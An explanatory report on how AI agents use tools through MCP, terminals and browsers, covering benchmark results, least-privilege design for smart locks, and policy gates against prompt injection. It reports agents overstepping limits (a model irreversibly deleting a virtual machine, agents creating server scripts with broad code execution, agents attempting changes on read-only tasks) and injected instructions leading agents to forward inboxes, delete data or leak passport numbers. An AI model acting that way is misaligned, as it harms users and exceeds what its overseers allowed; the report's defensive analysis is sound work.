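Esfandiarpoor and colleagues examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with hand-picked tools but failed when it had to search for them. In a third of these failures, the agent found a tool that looked relevant and changed its plan to fit it. For example, when asked to send someone a direct message, it found the tool for posting in a channel and mentioned the person there. In half of the failures, it found the right tools but ignored part of its instructions, for example by deleting only some of the repositories it was told to delete. The researchers suspect that the longer context distracted the model.

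Azure was much harder. Three of the six models completed nine of ten simple Azure tasks, such as deleting a particular resource. On seven complex tasks, such as repairing a broken application, no model completed more than one. The agents tended to assume the most common cause of a fault and often didn't check whether their repair worked. A shorter list of tools would not obviously fix these failures of diagnosis. The only Azure results are for agents that used tool search, so they don't show how much the huge catalogue contributed.

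In Jia and colleagues' desktop experiment, agents also did better with specific tools and a screen than with a screen alone. Adding tools raised o3's success rate from 8.3% to 20.4% with a 15-step limit, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 40.1% to 43.3% with a 50-step limit. These gains may overstate the benefit, because the researchers produced some of the tools from programs that had already solved tasks in the same benchmark. Reviewers removed tools that fitted only one task, but the rest were still unusually well matched to the benchmark's tasks.

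### A terminal against an incomplete catalogue

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. Their 729 tasks cover three business programs: ServiceNow (the researchers' employer) for support requests and equipment orders, GitLab for code, and ERPNext for business records. Each model attempted the tasks with existing MCP servers, with a browser, and with a command line (terminal) from which it could call the program's API.

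One task was to order an iPad Pro. The agent with MCP tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool to order it, so it opened a support ticket and failed. The browser agent got lost on the order page. The terminal agent made several faulty requests, read the error messages and completed the order at about a tenth of the browser agent's cost.

| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
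| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

The costs are averages over all attempts, including failures, so giving up early can lower an agent's average. Per completed task, Sonnet 4.6 cost about $1.55 with MCP tools and $0.77 with a terminal. Opus 4.6 cost about $1.50 with either.

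The terminal's advantage over the browser is mostly its lower cost. Three of the four models succeeded about equally often with either. The browser was clearly better for a few kinds of task, such as acting as another user in ServiceNow, which depends on information that the browser stores. Browser agents completed 95% of those tasks and terminal agents none.

The MCP agents did badly mainly because tools were missing. The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed something none of them could do. Across all three programs, 285 of the 729 tasks were impossible with the tools provided. When Bechard and colleagues counted only the other 444 tasks, the MCP agents succeeded 52% to 60% of the time and the terminal agents 73% to 79%, which roughly halves the gap. Much of the remaining gap came from tools with too few inputs. For example, a tool for creating an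 incident report might let the agent fill in only a handful of the dozens of fields the API accepts.

The researchers then replaced the whole list with a single tool, `api_call`, which takes a method, path, query and body and can send any request to the program's API. An agent with this tool had no command line or files, yet it completed 73.5% of the tasks with Sonnet 4.6 and 79.2% with Opus 4.6, as good as the terminal. It cost $0.15 and $0.25 per task, less than the terminal or the MCP tools. The terminal had therefore helped mainly by giving the agent unrestricted access to the API.

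In these figures, an attempt counts as a success if the requested record exists at the end. This test would miss most unwanted side effects, so Bechard and colleagues also checked the requests that the agents had sent. On tasks that only asked for information, terminal agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 attempts, and MCP agents in 2 of 466. One of these tasks asked for the secret token of a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token.

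### Why both results can hold

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues made sure their tools could complete every office task, and compared them with a text browser. Bechard and colleagues used public MCP servers without filling their gaps, and compared them with a terminal that could reach the whole API. In both experiments, the agent with nearly complete access to the API did well.

Both teams used GitLab, which shows the difference clearly. The public GitLab server in the terminal experiment had 81 tools but none for starring a project or following a user, although GitLab's API supports both. A catalogue of 1,085 tools made from the API should include them. But Bechard and colleagues didn't test a list that long, so their results don't show how much a complete catalogue would hinder the model. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues didn't test a single tool like `api_call`. Their agents also kept a command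 line and Python in all three set-ups, so their experiment shows the benefit of adding specific tools to general ones, not of replacing general tools with specific ones.

An experiment would settle the question if it gave the same model the same tasks twice, once with a complete catalogue of specific tools and tool search, and once with a single general API tool.

Neither experiment tested a narrow interface. The 18,505 tools in TheMCPCompany are specific, but together they can do almost anything the company's programs can. In one Azure task, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine and could not undo the deletion. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent that lacked a suitable tool used one of its 83 tools to create a script on ServiceNow's server, and such a script can run any code the account's permissions allow.

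An interface built for one job rarely needs enough tools for the length of the list to be a problem. The household's two tools would take about 300 tokens, and a company that lets an agent read and label GitHub issues needs perhaps five tools. Long lists are a problem for developers who want one agent to do everything, and they would have to give up narrowness whether they used specific or general tools.

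### Looking tools up

Developers who need a large catalogue can keep its tools out of the context window until the agent needs them. Anthropic's Tool Search Tool does this, much like the search function in TheMCPCompany. According to *Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), it cut the tokens used for tool definitions by 85% and raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74%. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, but the direction of the effect is consistent with what Jia and colleagues saw when they showed Gemini every tool at once.

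Tool search changes which definitions the model reads but doesn't change the tools. Each action still has its own name and schema, so a rule that blocks `delete_repository` still works. In TheMCPCompany, however, the agent calls every tool it finds through a second function, which takes the tool's name as an input. A gateway would have to check that input as well, because the function's own name is the same for every call.

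### Writing programs instead of calls

Besides tool definitions, the context window also fills with the data passed between tools. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent asked to take a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer record in Salesforce. Normally, the model calls the Drive tool, receives the whole transcript, and then writes it all out again as input to the Salesforce tool. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying mistakes.

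Long tool results alone can make models less accurate. Kate and colleagues asked models questions about the data that a tool returned. As the data grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 64%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 74% to 35%.

Under Anthropic's alternative, the model writes a short program that fetches the transcript and passes it straight to Salesforce. The program runs in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer, and the model sees only what the program prints. The tools appear to the model as files in folders, one folder for each server, so it opens only the two files it needs. Anthropic says this reduces the tokens in its example from 150,000 to 2,000 but doesn't explain how it arrived at either number.

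The method works especially well with large data. A program can search a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and return only the five relevant ones, and Anthropic uses the same approach to let Claude edit large Excel files. But the developer has to run and monitor a secure sandbox, which ordinary tool calls don't require. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, wrote that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because command-line programs did the same jobs more effectively.

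### From a thousand tools to two

Cloudflare took this further in February 2026, when it put its whole API behind an MCP server with just two tools. GitHub's 1,114 operations could shrink in the same way:

1. The server's author takes the individual tools off the list and keeps the OpenAPI document on the server, where it uses none of the model's context.
2. The author adds a tool called `search`. Its only input is a short program, which the server runs over the OpenAPI document to find suitable operations.
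3. The author adds a tool called `execute`. Its only input is also a program, which the server runs in a sandbox with a function for sending requests to the API.
4. The server adds the login to each request outside the sandbox. Cloudflare does this so that the program never holds the account's credentials.

To list the labels in a repository, an agent would first send `search` a program that picks out every path containing the word "labels":

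```js
async () => Object.entries(spec.paths)
  .filter(([path]) => path.includes("/labels"))
  .map(([path, methods]) => [path, Object.keys(methods)])
```

The server returns a few paths and their methods. The agent chooses one and sends a second program to `execute`:

```js
async () => {
  const labels = await request({
    method: "GET", path: "/repos/acme/shop/labels"
  });
  return labels.map(label => label.name);
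}
```

In Carey's example, a user wants to protect a website from an attack that floods it with traffic. The agent's first search narrows Cloudflare's 2,500 operations to ten that concern firewalls. A second search returns the allowed values for one of them. The agent then uses `execute` to list the existing rules and read their contents. The whole job takes four tool calls.

The two definitions take about 1,000 tokens, which Carey describes as a saving of 99.9%. Compared with the minimal schemas, the saving would still be 99.6%. Neither figure includes the tokens in the programs the model writes or the search results it reads. Both are relative to loading every definition at once, which tool search also avoids. Carey gives no success rates, so the best evidence that such a server would work well is the `api_call` experiment, in which one general tool did as well as a terminal.

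Intellibrain (2026) argues that this design is more durable than a list of tools, because the server would still need only two if the API grew tenfold. Those two tools would take up no more of the context window, but anyone reviewing what the agent can do would have ten times as many actions to check, and those actions would no longer be listed as tools.

### When the action space widens

Replacing tools with programs doesn't always give an agent more power. It depends on what the programs can call:

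| Tools before | What a program can call afterwards | Action space |
|---|---|---|
| One for every operation in the API | Every operation in the API | Unchanged |
| 51 chosen tools | The same 51 tools | Unchanged, but one program can repeat an action hundreds of times |
| 51 chosen tools | Every operation in the API | Wider |
| Any set | The same set, plus the open internet or the user's files | Wider |

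Anthropic's example keeps the existing tools, so by itself it adds no new effects outside the sandbox. But a program that calls those tools in a loop can make a mistake worse. An agent that deletes records one call at a time may notice a problem after the first deletion, while a program may delete them all before the model sees any result.

Cloudflare's new server widened the action space. The company previously offered a separate server for each product, with a fixed set of tools. The new server reaches the whole API, within the permissions that the user approves. It also reaches operations that Cloudflare adds later, with no new definition to review. Cloudflare avoided the last kind of widening in the table, since the server's sandbox has no files and no outside internet access by default.

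In the GitHub example, the agent could replace `GET` with `DELETE` and shorten the path to `/repos/acme/shop`. If the account had permission, the program would then delete the repository instead of listing its labels. An administrator who sees only tool names would see a call to `execute` in both cases.

### What newer models may change

All these experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-4o, the strongest model in Kate and colleagues' experiment, dates from 2024. TheMCPCompany and OSWorld-MCP used models from 2025, and the terminal experiment used models from early 2026. The accuracy figures for long lists are probably the most out of date. Even within TheMCPCompany, searching the catalogue instead of receiving hand-picked tools lowered GPT-5's score by two points and GPT-5-mini's by seventeen.

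The browser comparisons may not hold either. Browser agents in TheMCPCompany averaged 38.7 points, while those in the terminal experiment completed 69% to 80% of their tasks. The tasks, scoring and browsers all differed, so better models explain only part of the gap. But if browser agents keep improving, specific tools will have a smaller advantage in accuracy. Their cost advantage may last longer, because a browser agent has to process whole pages to find one button.

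Weaker models lost the least ground when they used ready-made MCP tools. Bechard and colleagues repeated their tests with two small open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The small models' success rates were lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 34 to 44 points with a browser, 23 to 31 with a terminal, and only 5 to 14 with MCP tools. Ready-made tools spare a weak model the work of figuring out an API. Both models still did best with the terminal, so this help did not make up for the missing tools.

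Gaps in a catalogue will matter as much next year as they do now, because even a better model can't call a tool that doesn't exist. The benchmark counted the unordered iPad as a failure because the agent was supposed to buy one. A company that wants its agent to answer questions about equipment but never order any would leave out the same tool on purpose and be satisfied with the support ticket.

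## What protection is lost when a shared action becomes broader, and can it be restored?

A company that doesn't give its agent the ordering tool is applying least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. The principle is much older than agents, but it suits them because a language model can misread a request, or follow instructions that someone hid in an email as if they came from its user. Least privilege limits the damage from these mistakes, though it doesn't make them less common.

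A broad action weakens that limit, because permission to use it covers more effects and its name reveals less about any particular call. Checks on the inputs can restore most of the protection if whoever writes them can find out what the inputs mean. But a common standard saves less work if every adopter has to write its own checks.

### One request through three interfaces

Suppose a resident tells the household's agent to lock the front door. With the specific tool, the model calls `lock_door` with the input "front". With a generic device tool like SimuHome's `execute_command`, it names the device, the cluster and the command:

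```json
{
  "device": "front_door",
  "endpoint": 1,
  "cluster": "DoorLock",
  "command": "LockDoor"
}
```

With a tool that sends any request to the lock maker's web service, it might write this:

```
POST /devices/8841/messages
{ "code": 7, "value": 1 }
```

All three calls lock the door, but they give a permission rule different things to check.

| Interface | What a rule can check before the call runs | What a mistaken call could do |
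|---|---|---|
| `lock_door` | The tool's name, which already settles the effect, and the choice of door | Lock the wrong door, or lock somebody out |
| `execute_command` with checked inputs | The device, cluster and command, whose meanings Matter fixes | The same, plus anything that a gap in the check lets through |
| Raw request | The address, the method and some numbers whose meaning only the maker defines | Anything the maker's service allows the account to do, such as unlocking the door or adding a PIN code |

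The generic tool is as safe as the specific one if its check permits `LockDoor` on the front door and nothing else. It is much less safe if the household lists forbidden commands instead of permitted ones. A rule against `UnlockDoor` doesn't cover `UnlockWithTimeout`, which unlocks the door for a set number of seconds, or `UnboltDoor`, which draws back the bolt without pulling the latch. According to the machine-readable definition in Pigweed, unbolting was added in the seventh revision of the Door Lock cluster, so a list of forbidden commands that was complete under the sixth revision would not cover it.

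The check also has to cover settings. A Matter lock can have a "passage" mode, meant for a shop during opening hours, that lets people open the door without a code. An agent that could change the lock's operating mode might not need an unlock command to let someone in.

A household could check the raw request just as strictly by permitting only that exact message to device 8841. But only the maker's documentation explains the numbers in a raw request, so each rule works for only one product.

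### Four hints about a tool

Since March 2025, MCP has let tool authors describe a tool's risk with four standard yes-or-no labels in its definition. Home Assistant asks its developers for the same four declarations. A post on tool annotations explains the labels and their defaults (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Label | What it tells the agent product | Value if the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
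| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves everything as it was | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something instead of only adding to it | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether the agent can safely repeat the same call | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside systems, such as the web | Yes |

An agent product might run a read-only tool without asking the user and show a warning before running a destructive one. It might also treat the results of an open-world tool as less trustworthy, since a stranger could have written them.

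The specification calls these labels hints because the server's author writes them and MCP has no way to check them. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an agent product could use a label it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that products should ignore all labels from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification requires products to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each product decide how much weight to give them.

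The compromise works reasonably well for a company that runs its own servers, because the company can check its own labels. It helps much less with a server from an unknown author. According to the post, most products treat installing a server as a sign of trust and make no further distinction.

Even an accurate label applies to a whole tool. If a calendar has a single tool that can look up, change or delete appointments, its author has to label it as destructive and not read-only, because some calls delete appointments. A product that asks for confirmation before using a destructive tool would then interrupt the user every time the agent looked up an appointment. A user who tires of this may approve the tool permanently, which would also approve deletions. Separate tools for reading and deleting would avoid the problem. A group working on MCP's annotations is also considering labels that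 a product would evaluate at the time of the call, which could distinguish lookups from deletions in a merged tool.

The labels are also too coarse to distinguish some narrow tools. `lock_door` and `unlock_door` would probably have the same four values, since both change something, neither deletes data, repeating either has no further effect, and both act only within the home. A product that relied only on the labels could not permit one and block the other.

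Labels on single tools can't capture the risks that come from combining them. An agent that can read private email, receive text from strangers and send messages outside the company could pass private information to a stranger, even if each tool is acceptable alone. Several proposed annotations would mark tools that handle private or untrusted data, so that a product could restrict outgoing messages once an agent had seen both. Model Context Protocol listed five such proposals in March 2026, while its group's charter counts six. These labels would only inform a decision, and guaranteeing that data can't leave requires network controls or a sandbox.

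### Can a Matter lock allow locking and forbid unlocking?

Matter has real enforcement where MCP has hints. Every device keeps an access control list and refuses requests that the list does not cover. According to Nordic Semiconductor's *Access Control Guide*, each entry names the controllers it applies to, a privilege level and, optionally, the parts of the device it covers. There are four main levels, and each includes those below it:

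- View lets a controller read the device's state.
- Operate lets it use the device's main functions.
- Manage lets it change lasting settings.
- Administer lets it change the access control list itself.

An entry can apply to one cluster, one endpoint or one type of device, but it has no field for a single command. `LockDoor` and `UnlockDoor` are both in the Door Lock cluster, and by default a controller needs Operate for any command. With View, the household's agent could report whether the door was locked but could not lock it. Giving the agent Operate so that it could lock the door would also let it unlock the door.

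The lock's own settings don't separate locking from unlocking either. In the definitions that Matter.js generates from the specification, the setting that requires a PIN code for remote operation and the setting that disables the lock's motor for remote commands each cover both actions. The `NoRemoteLockUnlock` mode also blocks both. The On/Off cluster has an `OffOnly` feature for devices that nobody should switch on remotely, but none of the Door Lock cluster's 13 features limits remote commands to locking.

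Matter also lets a device keep an access restriction list, which can forbid a single command. The list applies to everyone on one fabric, Matter's term for a group of devices and controllers under common administration. If the household used one fabric for everything, a ban on `UnlockDoor` would also stop the residents' phones from unlocking the door. To block only the agent, the household would have to put it on its own fabric.

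Restriction lists are also optional. They exist for devices that a company manages, such as a router from an internet provider, and the specification limits their use further. A household's controller can request a review of the restrictions but can't write them. *Managed ACL*, a change to Matter's open-source software kit, relies on the device's application to set and maintain them. A household can therefore use restriction lists only if the lock maker has built them in and provides a way to set them.

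The standard could offer a simpler solution, because a device type may require a higher privilege than the cluster normally does. In an example from Matter.js, anyone with the Operate privilege may configure a fan's speed settings, but an industrial version of the fan could restrict this to controllers with Manage. A new lock type could likewise leave locking at Operate and raise unlocking to Manage. If a household gave its agent Operate and its phones Manage, the lock itself would reject an unlock command from the agent.

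Until such a type exists, the household has to separate locking from unlocking in the software between the agent and the lock. That software often has far more access than it needs, because the controller that first sets up a device automatically receives the Administer privilege over the whole device. If the agent works through that controller and the check on its commands fails, the lock will accept `UnlockDoor`. A second controller with only the Operate privilege would at least keep the agent from changing the access list. The list has room for this controller, because devices must support at least three entries per fabric and the original administrator normally uses one.

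### Narrowing a broad standard again

The hypothetical lock type would be a profile, a published restriction of a standard to the parts and values allowed for one use. A profile for agents that secure a home at night might permit only two things in the cluster, calling `LockDoor` and reading the lock's state. Someone would have to go through the lock's commands and settings once, and every household with a Matter lock could then use the profile. Software or a device would still have to enforce it.

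A developer can also fix or list the values of a broad tool's inputs. For a generic device tool, the narrow version could look like this:

```json
"properties": {
  "device": { "enum": ["front_door", "back_door"] },
  "cluster": { "const": "DoorLock" },
  "command": { "const": "LockDoor" }
},
"required": ["device", "cluster", "command"],
"additionalProperties": false
```

`const` allows exactly one value and `enum` allows a short list. This tool has the same two possible effects as `lock_door`, even though it uses the general format. The server must reject any call that doesn't match the schema, because the model may not follow a schema that it only reads. The method works well for doors and commands but poorly for free text, because no list of values can ensure that an email contains nothing confidential.

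Switching tools off requires the least thought, but it helps only where the unwanted action has its own tool. A household could switch off `unlock_door`, but if the door is unlocked through `execute_command`, the household would have to switch off that tool's other actions too. Only about a quarter of the official servers that rely on REST offer the option to switch tools off.

Credentials with limited scope protect the household even if the agent's own software fails, because the service or device checks them. Their weakness is that the scopes are broad. Matter's Operate privilege covers both locking and unlocking, and GitHub's `repo` scope covers both reading workflow details and starting workflows. Separately, the current Model Context Protocol specification prohibits an agent product from reusing credentials from one login service with another.

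A policy check examines each call and its inputs just before the call runs. The check can run in the agent product or in a gateway that all of a company's agents pass through. The July 2026 version of MCP makes gateways more useful because it lets a tool's author choose inputs to be copied into the headers of a web request. A gateway could then identify the command as `LockDoor` without reading the whole message. Policy checks are the most flexible method and can apply to tools designed by others, so they are the most likely remedy for an action that has already become too broad.

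### How well do argument policies work?

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built and tested such a system in *Progent*. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

The right permissions depend on the task, so in Progent a language model drafts a policy for each request and revises it as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a stranger's instruction to forward the inbox. No rule allows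 the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent finishes the summary.

The stranger's instruction could also mislead the model that drafts the policies. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ counts as a narrowing when

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

which means that the old policy already allowed everything the new one does. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, makes this comparison without any judgement by a language model. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but an expansion needs approval from a person or from a rule set up in advance.

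Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of realistic tasks in which some of the data contains an attacker's instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that the agents remained about as useful for their users' own tasks. This matters because a system that blocked every call would also stop these attacks. Other studies, such as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), count completed tasks separately with and without an attack under way.

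Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so the system would interrupt a person fairly rarely. The protection still depends on that person reading each request, because someone who approves every expansion without reading it would also approve the harmful ones.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) found in its own AgentDojo tests that rules do less well when they check only the kind of action. In 14 of its failures (78%), the attack used the same kind of action as the user's task. If a user has asked an agent to pay a bill, for example, a rule that permits payments won't block one to the wrong payee, but a rule that checks the payee can. A household loses the same protection when its rule covers "door commands" instead of `LockDoor`.

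Argument policies also have limits that better enforcement can't remove. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them by hand. Progent also governs only tool calls, so it would not stop an attacker from making the agent give its user a false answer.

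### One rule set behind many agents

Bad rules can be copied as easily as good ones, and *NOMOS* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence of both. NOMOS turns a written policy into a gate that checks tool calls. The researchers used the same rule sets with two language models, Gemma and Llama, on all four parts of AgentDojo.

In the banking tests, attacks succeeded against the two unprotected models 46.5% and 44.1% of the time, and none succeeded with the gate in place. In the Slack tests, the unprotected rates were 70.5% and 59.0%, and the gate again stopped every harmful action. AgentDojo still scored 10.5% of the protected Llama tests as successful attacks because it counts some attempts and text answers in which no harmful call ran. The rules did not have to be rewritten for the second model, which a shared policy should make possible.

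The flaws carried over too. One rule in the travel tests was weaker than the written clause it was based on, and the same unwanted calendar event got through with both models. In another test, Llama emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The gate worked correctly, but the written policy did not forbid sending them. AgentDojo's scoring also did not count some harm. In nine of the office tests, Llama carried out deletions that an attacker had ordered, and some payments that attackers had requested went to the user's existing payees.

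Suppose 1,000 companies each write their own rule, and each rule has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. On average, 50 companies are exposed. If they all use one shared rule with the same 5% chance, the average is still 50, but either all 1,000 are exposed or none are. Sharing lowers the average only if the shared rule gets better review. If review cuts the chance of a flaw to 1%, the average falls to 10 companies, but there is still a 1% chance that all 1,000 are exposed.

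A shared rule may be better reviewed, because 1,000 companies together can fund far more review than any one of them could alone. They could also fix a flaw once for everybody, provided they all install the fix. But an attacker gains more from finding a flaw in a rule that everybody uses, and each company may check a shared rule less carefully because it assumes another already has. Separate rules can share flaws too, since their authors often copy the same examples.

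Defaults spread as rules do. MCP's cautious defaults protect users of every product that follows them strictly, but Model Context Protocol reports that not all products do. Matter's automatic grant of the Administer privilege is convenient and probably necessary for setting up a device, but it gives an agent on the main controller more power than it needs in every home that keeps this default.

Shared review could also make MCP's labels more trustworthy. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* proposes that a curated registry inspect each server's source code and confirm, for example, that a tool labeled read-only never writes. Every company using the registry could then rely on the label. Stacklok has a commercial interest in such registries, but the proposal is sound within limits. The registry would have to repeat the inspection whenever a server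 changed, and public servers change often.

### Who writes the profiles?

If each adopter of a standard has to write a separate profile, adopters repeat much of the work the standard was meant to share. Suppose 100 companies use the same 30 services through MCP. If each company writes its own restrictions for each service, the total is 3,000 sets. If each server's developer instead publishes four profiles, such as one for reading and one for customer support, the total is 120. An action vocabulary reduces the total further, because one lock profile can serve every brand of lock.

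Adopters still have to supply some details themselves. A shared profile can limit payments to approved payees, but only the company knows which payees it approves. It can limit an agent to locking doors, but only the household knows which lock is on the front door. These details are usually much shorter than the profile, so a good profile leaves just a few fields for the adopter to fill in.

The people who could write profiles most easily don't always have the strongest reason to. A server's author knows what every operation does but gains most when customers use many of them. A customer would suffer from a mistake but may not understand the service well enough to write a safe rule. Large companies can pay for the work, while households and small firms mostly depend on what the platform provides. Model Context Protocol describes a similar split among its users. Companies that adopt agents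 want more labels than MCP has, while developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and prefer sandboxes.

Having a ready-made profile doesn't guarantee that people will use it. GitHub's read-only mode takes one setting, and about 17% of its users have it switched on. Many of the others presumably need their agents to write, which suggests that a single read-only profile is too restrictive for most work and that useful profiles would have to permit particular changes.

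Language models can do part of the writing, as in Progent, but people then have to review or approve what the models propose. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) proposes limiting such judgements by sending only suspicious calls to a second model. With either approach, the household still has to decide what its agent is for. If the residents also want the agent to let in a plumber, a lock-only profile will stop it, and they will have to open the door themselves or permit `UnlockDoor`.

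## When does a shared standard pay for itself, now that AI can write adapters?

A language model that can draft an access policy can also write an adapter, often in minutes. This weakens the case for a shared standard, which has to save its adopters at least as much work as it took to create. But writing code is only part of the adopters' work, and the rest can still be enough to justify a standard.

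### From fourteen adopters to a hundred

Suppose several companies want a narrow set of tools for smart locks. Each can design and build its own, which takes b hours. Or they can agree on a standard, which takes F hours once, and then each writes an adapter to it in a hours. With N adopters, the standard saves work when F + N × a is less than N × b, or

**N > F / (b − a)**

The hours in this example are invented. If F = 400, b = 40 and a = 10, each adopter saves 30 hours, and the standard saves time overall once it has 14 adopters. If AI cuts b to 8 and a to 4, each adopter saves only four hours, and the standard needs more than 100 adopters to save time overall. A group of 20 companies would have saved 200 hours by agreeing on a standard before AI, but would now lose 320.

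The threshold rises because AI has cut the cost of code but not F. If all three costs fell by the same proportion, the threshold would stay the same. AI can draft a specification and look for gaps in it, but rival companies still have to agree on details such as whether "lock" includes the bolt, so F will probably fall less than the cost of code.

The model also includes only one separate interface per company. A lock that has to work with five platforms may need five interfaces. At eight hours each, b is back to 40, and 12 adopters are enough even when AI writes the adapters.

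### The costs that cheap code leaves

Adapters that AI can write with little effort still need a security review. A shared vocabulary splits that work into one review of the actions, which serves everyone, and a shorter review of each adapter. The table adds the hours for this and other work one item at a time, again using invented figures.

| Costs included | Creating and running the standard | Each separate tool set | Each adapter | Adopters needed |
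|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by hand | 400 | 40 | 10 | 14 |
| Code written with AI | 400 | 8 | 4 | 101 |
| AI code and security review | 480 | 38 | 14 | 21 |
| The same, with five years of upkeep | 980 | 98 | 34 | 16 |
| The same, with 60 hours of certification | 980 | 98 | 94 | 246 |

For a group of 50 companies, adding review time is enough to make the standard take less work than separate tool sets. Writing the code with AI takes 400 hours for separate tool sets and 600 for the standard. With review included, separate tool sets take 1,900 hours and the standard takes 1,180.

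The fourth row assumes that upkeep takes 12 hours a year for a separate tool set, four for an adapter and 100 for the standard itself. Upkeep matters more the longer people use the tools, and over many years the time spent writing the original code hardly affects the comparison.

Certification has the opposite effect because only adopters of the standard spend time on it. If it took 64 hours instead of 60, it would cancel each adopter's savings, and the standard would never save time overall, however many companies joined.

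Liability is harder to express in hours, but a company can estimate its cost by multiplying the chance of a failure by the likely loss. A 1% chance of a $50,000 claim adds $500 to the expected cost of a tool set. Cheaper code doesn't make the claim smaller. A standard helps if its review makes failures rarer or if someone else takes on the responsibility. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Certification* lists some protections in licensing intellectual property among the benefits of certifying a product, but no cover for a customer's losses if a certified lock fails and a burglar gets in.

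### What Matter charges

The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Impact the Future of the IoT* gives real prices for taking part in Matter and the Alliance's other standards.

| Membership | Yearly fee | Fee for each newly certified product | Influence over the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate | None | $2,500, plus $500 a year, to rebrand another member's certified product | No vote |
| Adopter | $7,500 | $3,000 | No vote |
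| Participant | $21,500 | $2,000 | Votes in working groups |
| Promoter | $112,500, plus a joining fee | $2,000 | Final approval of standards and a board seat |

An Adopter with one lamp pays $10,500 in its first year. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, that equals 105 hours of work, well above the 64 hours that the standard saves each adopter in the table before certification costs are counted. A maker that certifies ten lamps in a year pays $3,750 for each.

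Besides these fees, makers must pay for a test of every new product at an authorised laboratory, which quotes its own price. They also pay separately for the digital certificates used to verify that devices are genuine, according to the news site Stacey on IoT.

Radio standards have fees too. They could add $18,600 in the first year for a lamp that used Thread, a low-power home network, and Bluetooth for setup, at the rates listed in matter-smarthome's *Matter Certification* in March 2023. Makers that buy ready-made radio modules can avoid many of the tests by submitting the chip maker's documents. Makers would face some of this expense even without Matter, since any Bluetooth lamp has to meet Bluetooth's requirements.

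More than 600 companies take part in the Alliance despite these costs, so they must expect benefits that aren't in the table, such as access to several companies' hubs and sales to people who look for the logo.

The Alliance has also reduced some of the testing that makers pay for. Besides Matter certification, makers often want badges such as "Works with Google Home", and each platform used to run its own test. Apple began accepting results from the Alliance's shared laboratory in January 2025, according to CE Pro's *Apple Partners with CSA On Matter “Works With” Program* (2025). Google and Samsung were to follow that year, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Driving Innovation with the Alliance Interop Lab and Two New Certification Programs*. The laboratory connects each device to several companies' apps and hubs, and checks that it still works after repeated use and a power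 cut. Google's *Alliance Interop Test Lab integration transition* describes a later phase in which Google will accept only the shared laboratory's results for Matter devices.

If all three platforms accepted the same test, and each platform's own test would have taken 30 hours, a maker that wanted all three badges would save 60 hours per product. In the invented example, this would bring the threshold back down from 246 adopters to 16. A standards body can therefore greatly reduce the number of adopters needed by getting its largest members to accept the same test.

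Certification can also make upkeep harder. Makers complained that recertifying a product after each software update was expensive and complicated, which gave them a reason to delay fixes. In November 2024 the Alliance introduced a faster process that lets makers release bug and security fixes first and recertify shortly afterwards. It also lets trained members run the approved tests themselves.

### What a new version costs

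Server authors pay no comparable membership fee for MCP, but they have to keep up with its revisions. The amount of work the July 2026 version caused depended mainly on whether a server relied on sessions.

Park's *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (2026) gives the example of Legalize-KR, a server for looking up South Korean law. Each request already contains the law's name and the article number, so the server doesn't need to remember earlier requests and should need only modest changes. A server that controls a browser or handles a payment in several steps may need a new design. OpenTweet's *Migrating an MCP server to the 2026-07-28 spec* (2026), written by the operator of a hosted server, reports that a server's tool code can stay, but the layer that connects the tools to agents has to change.

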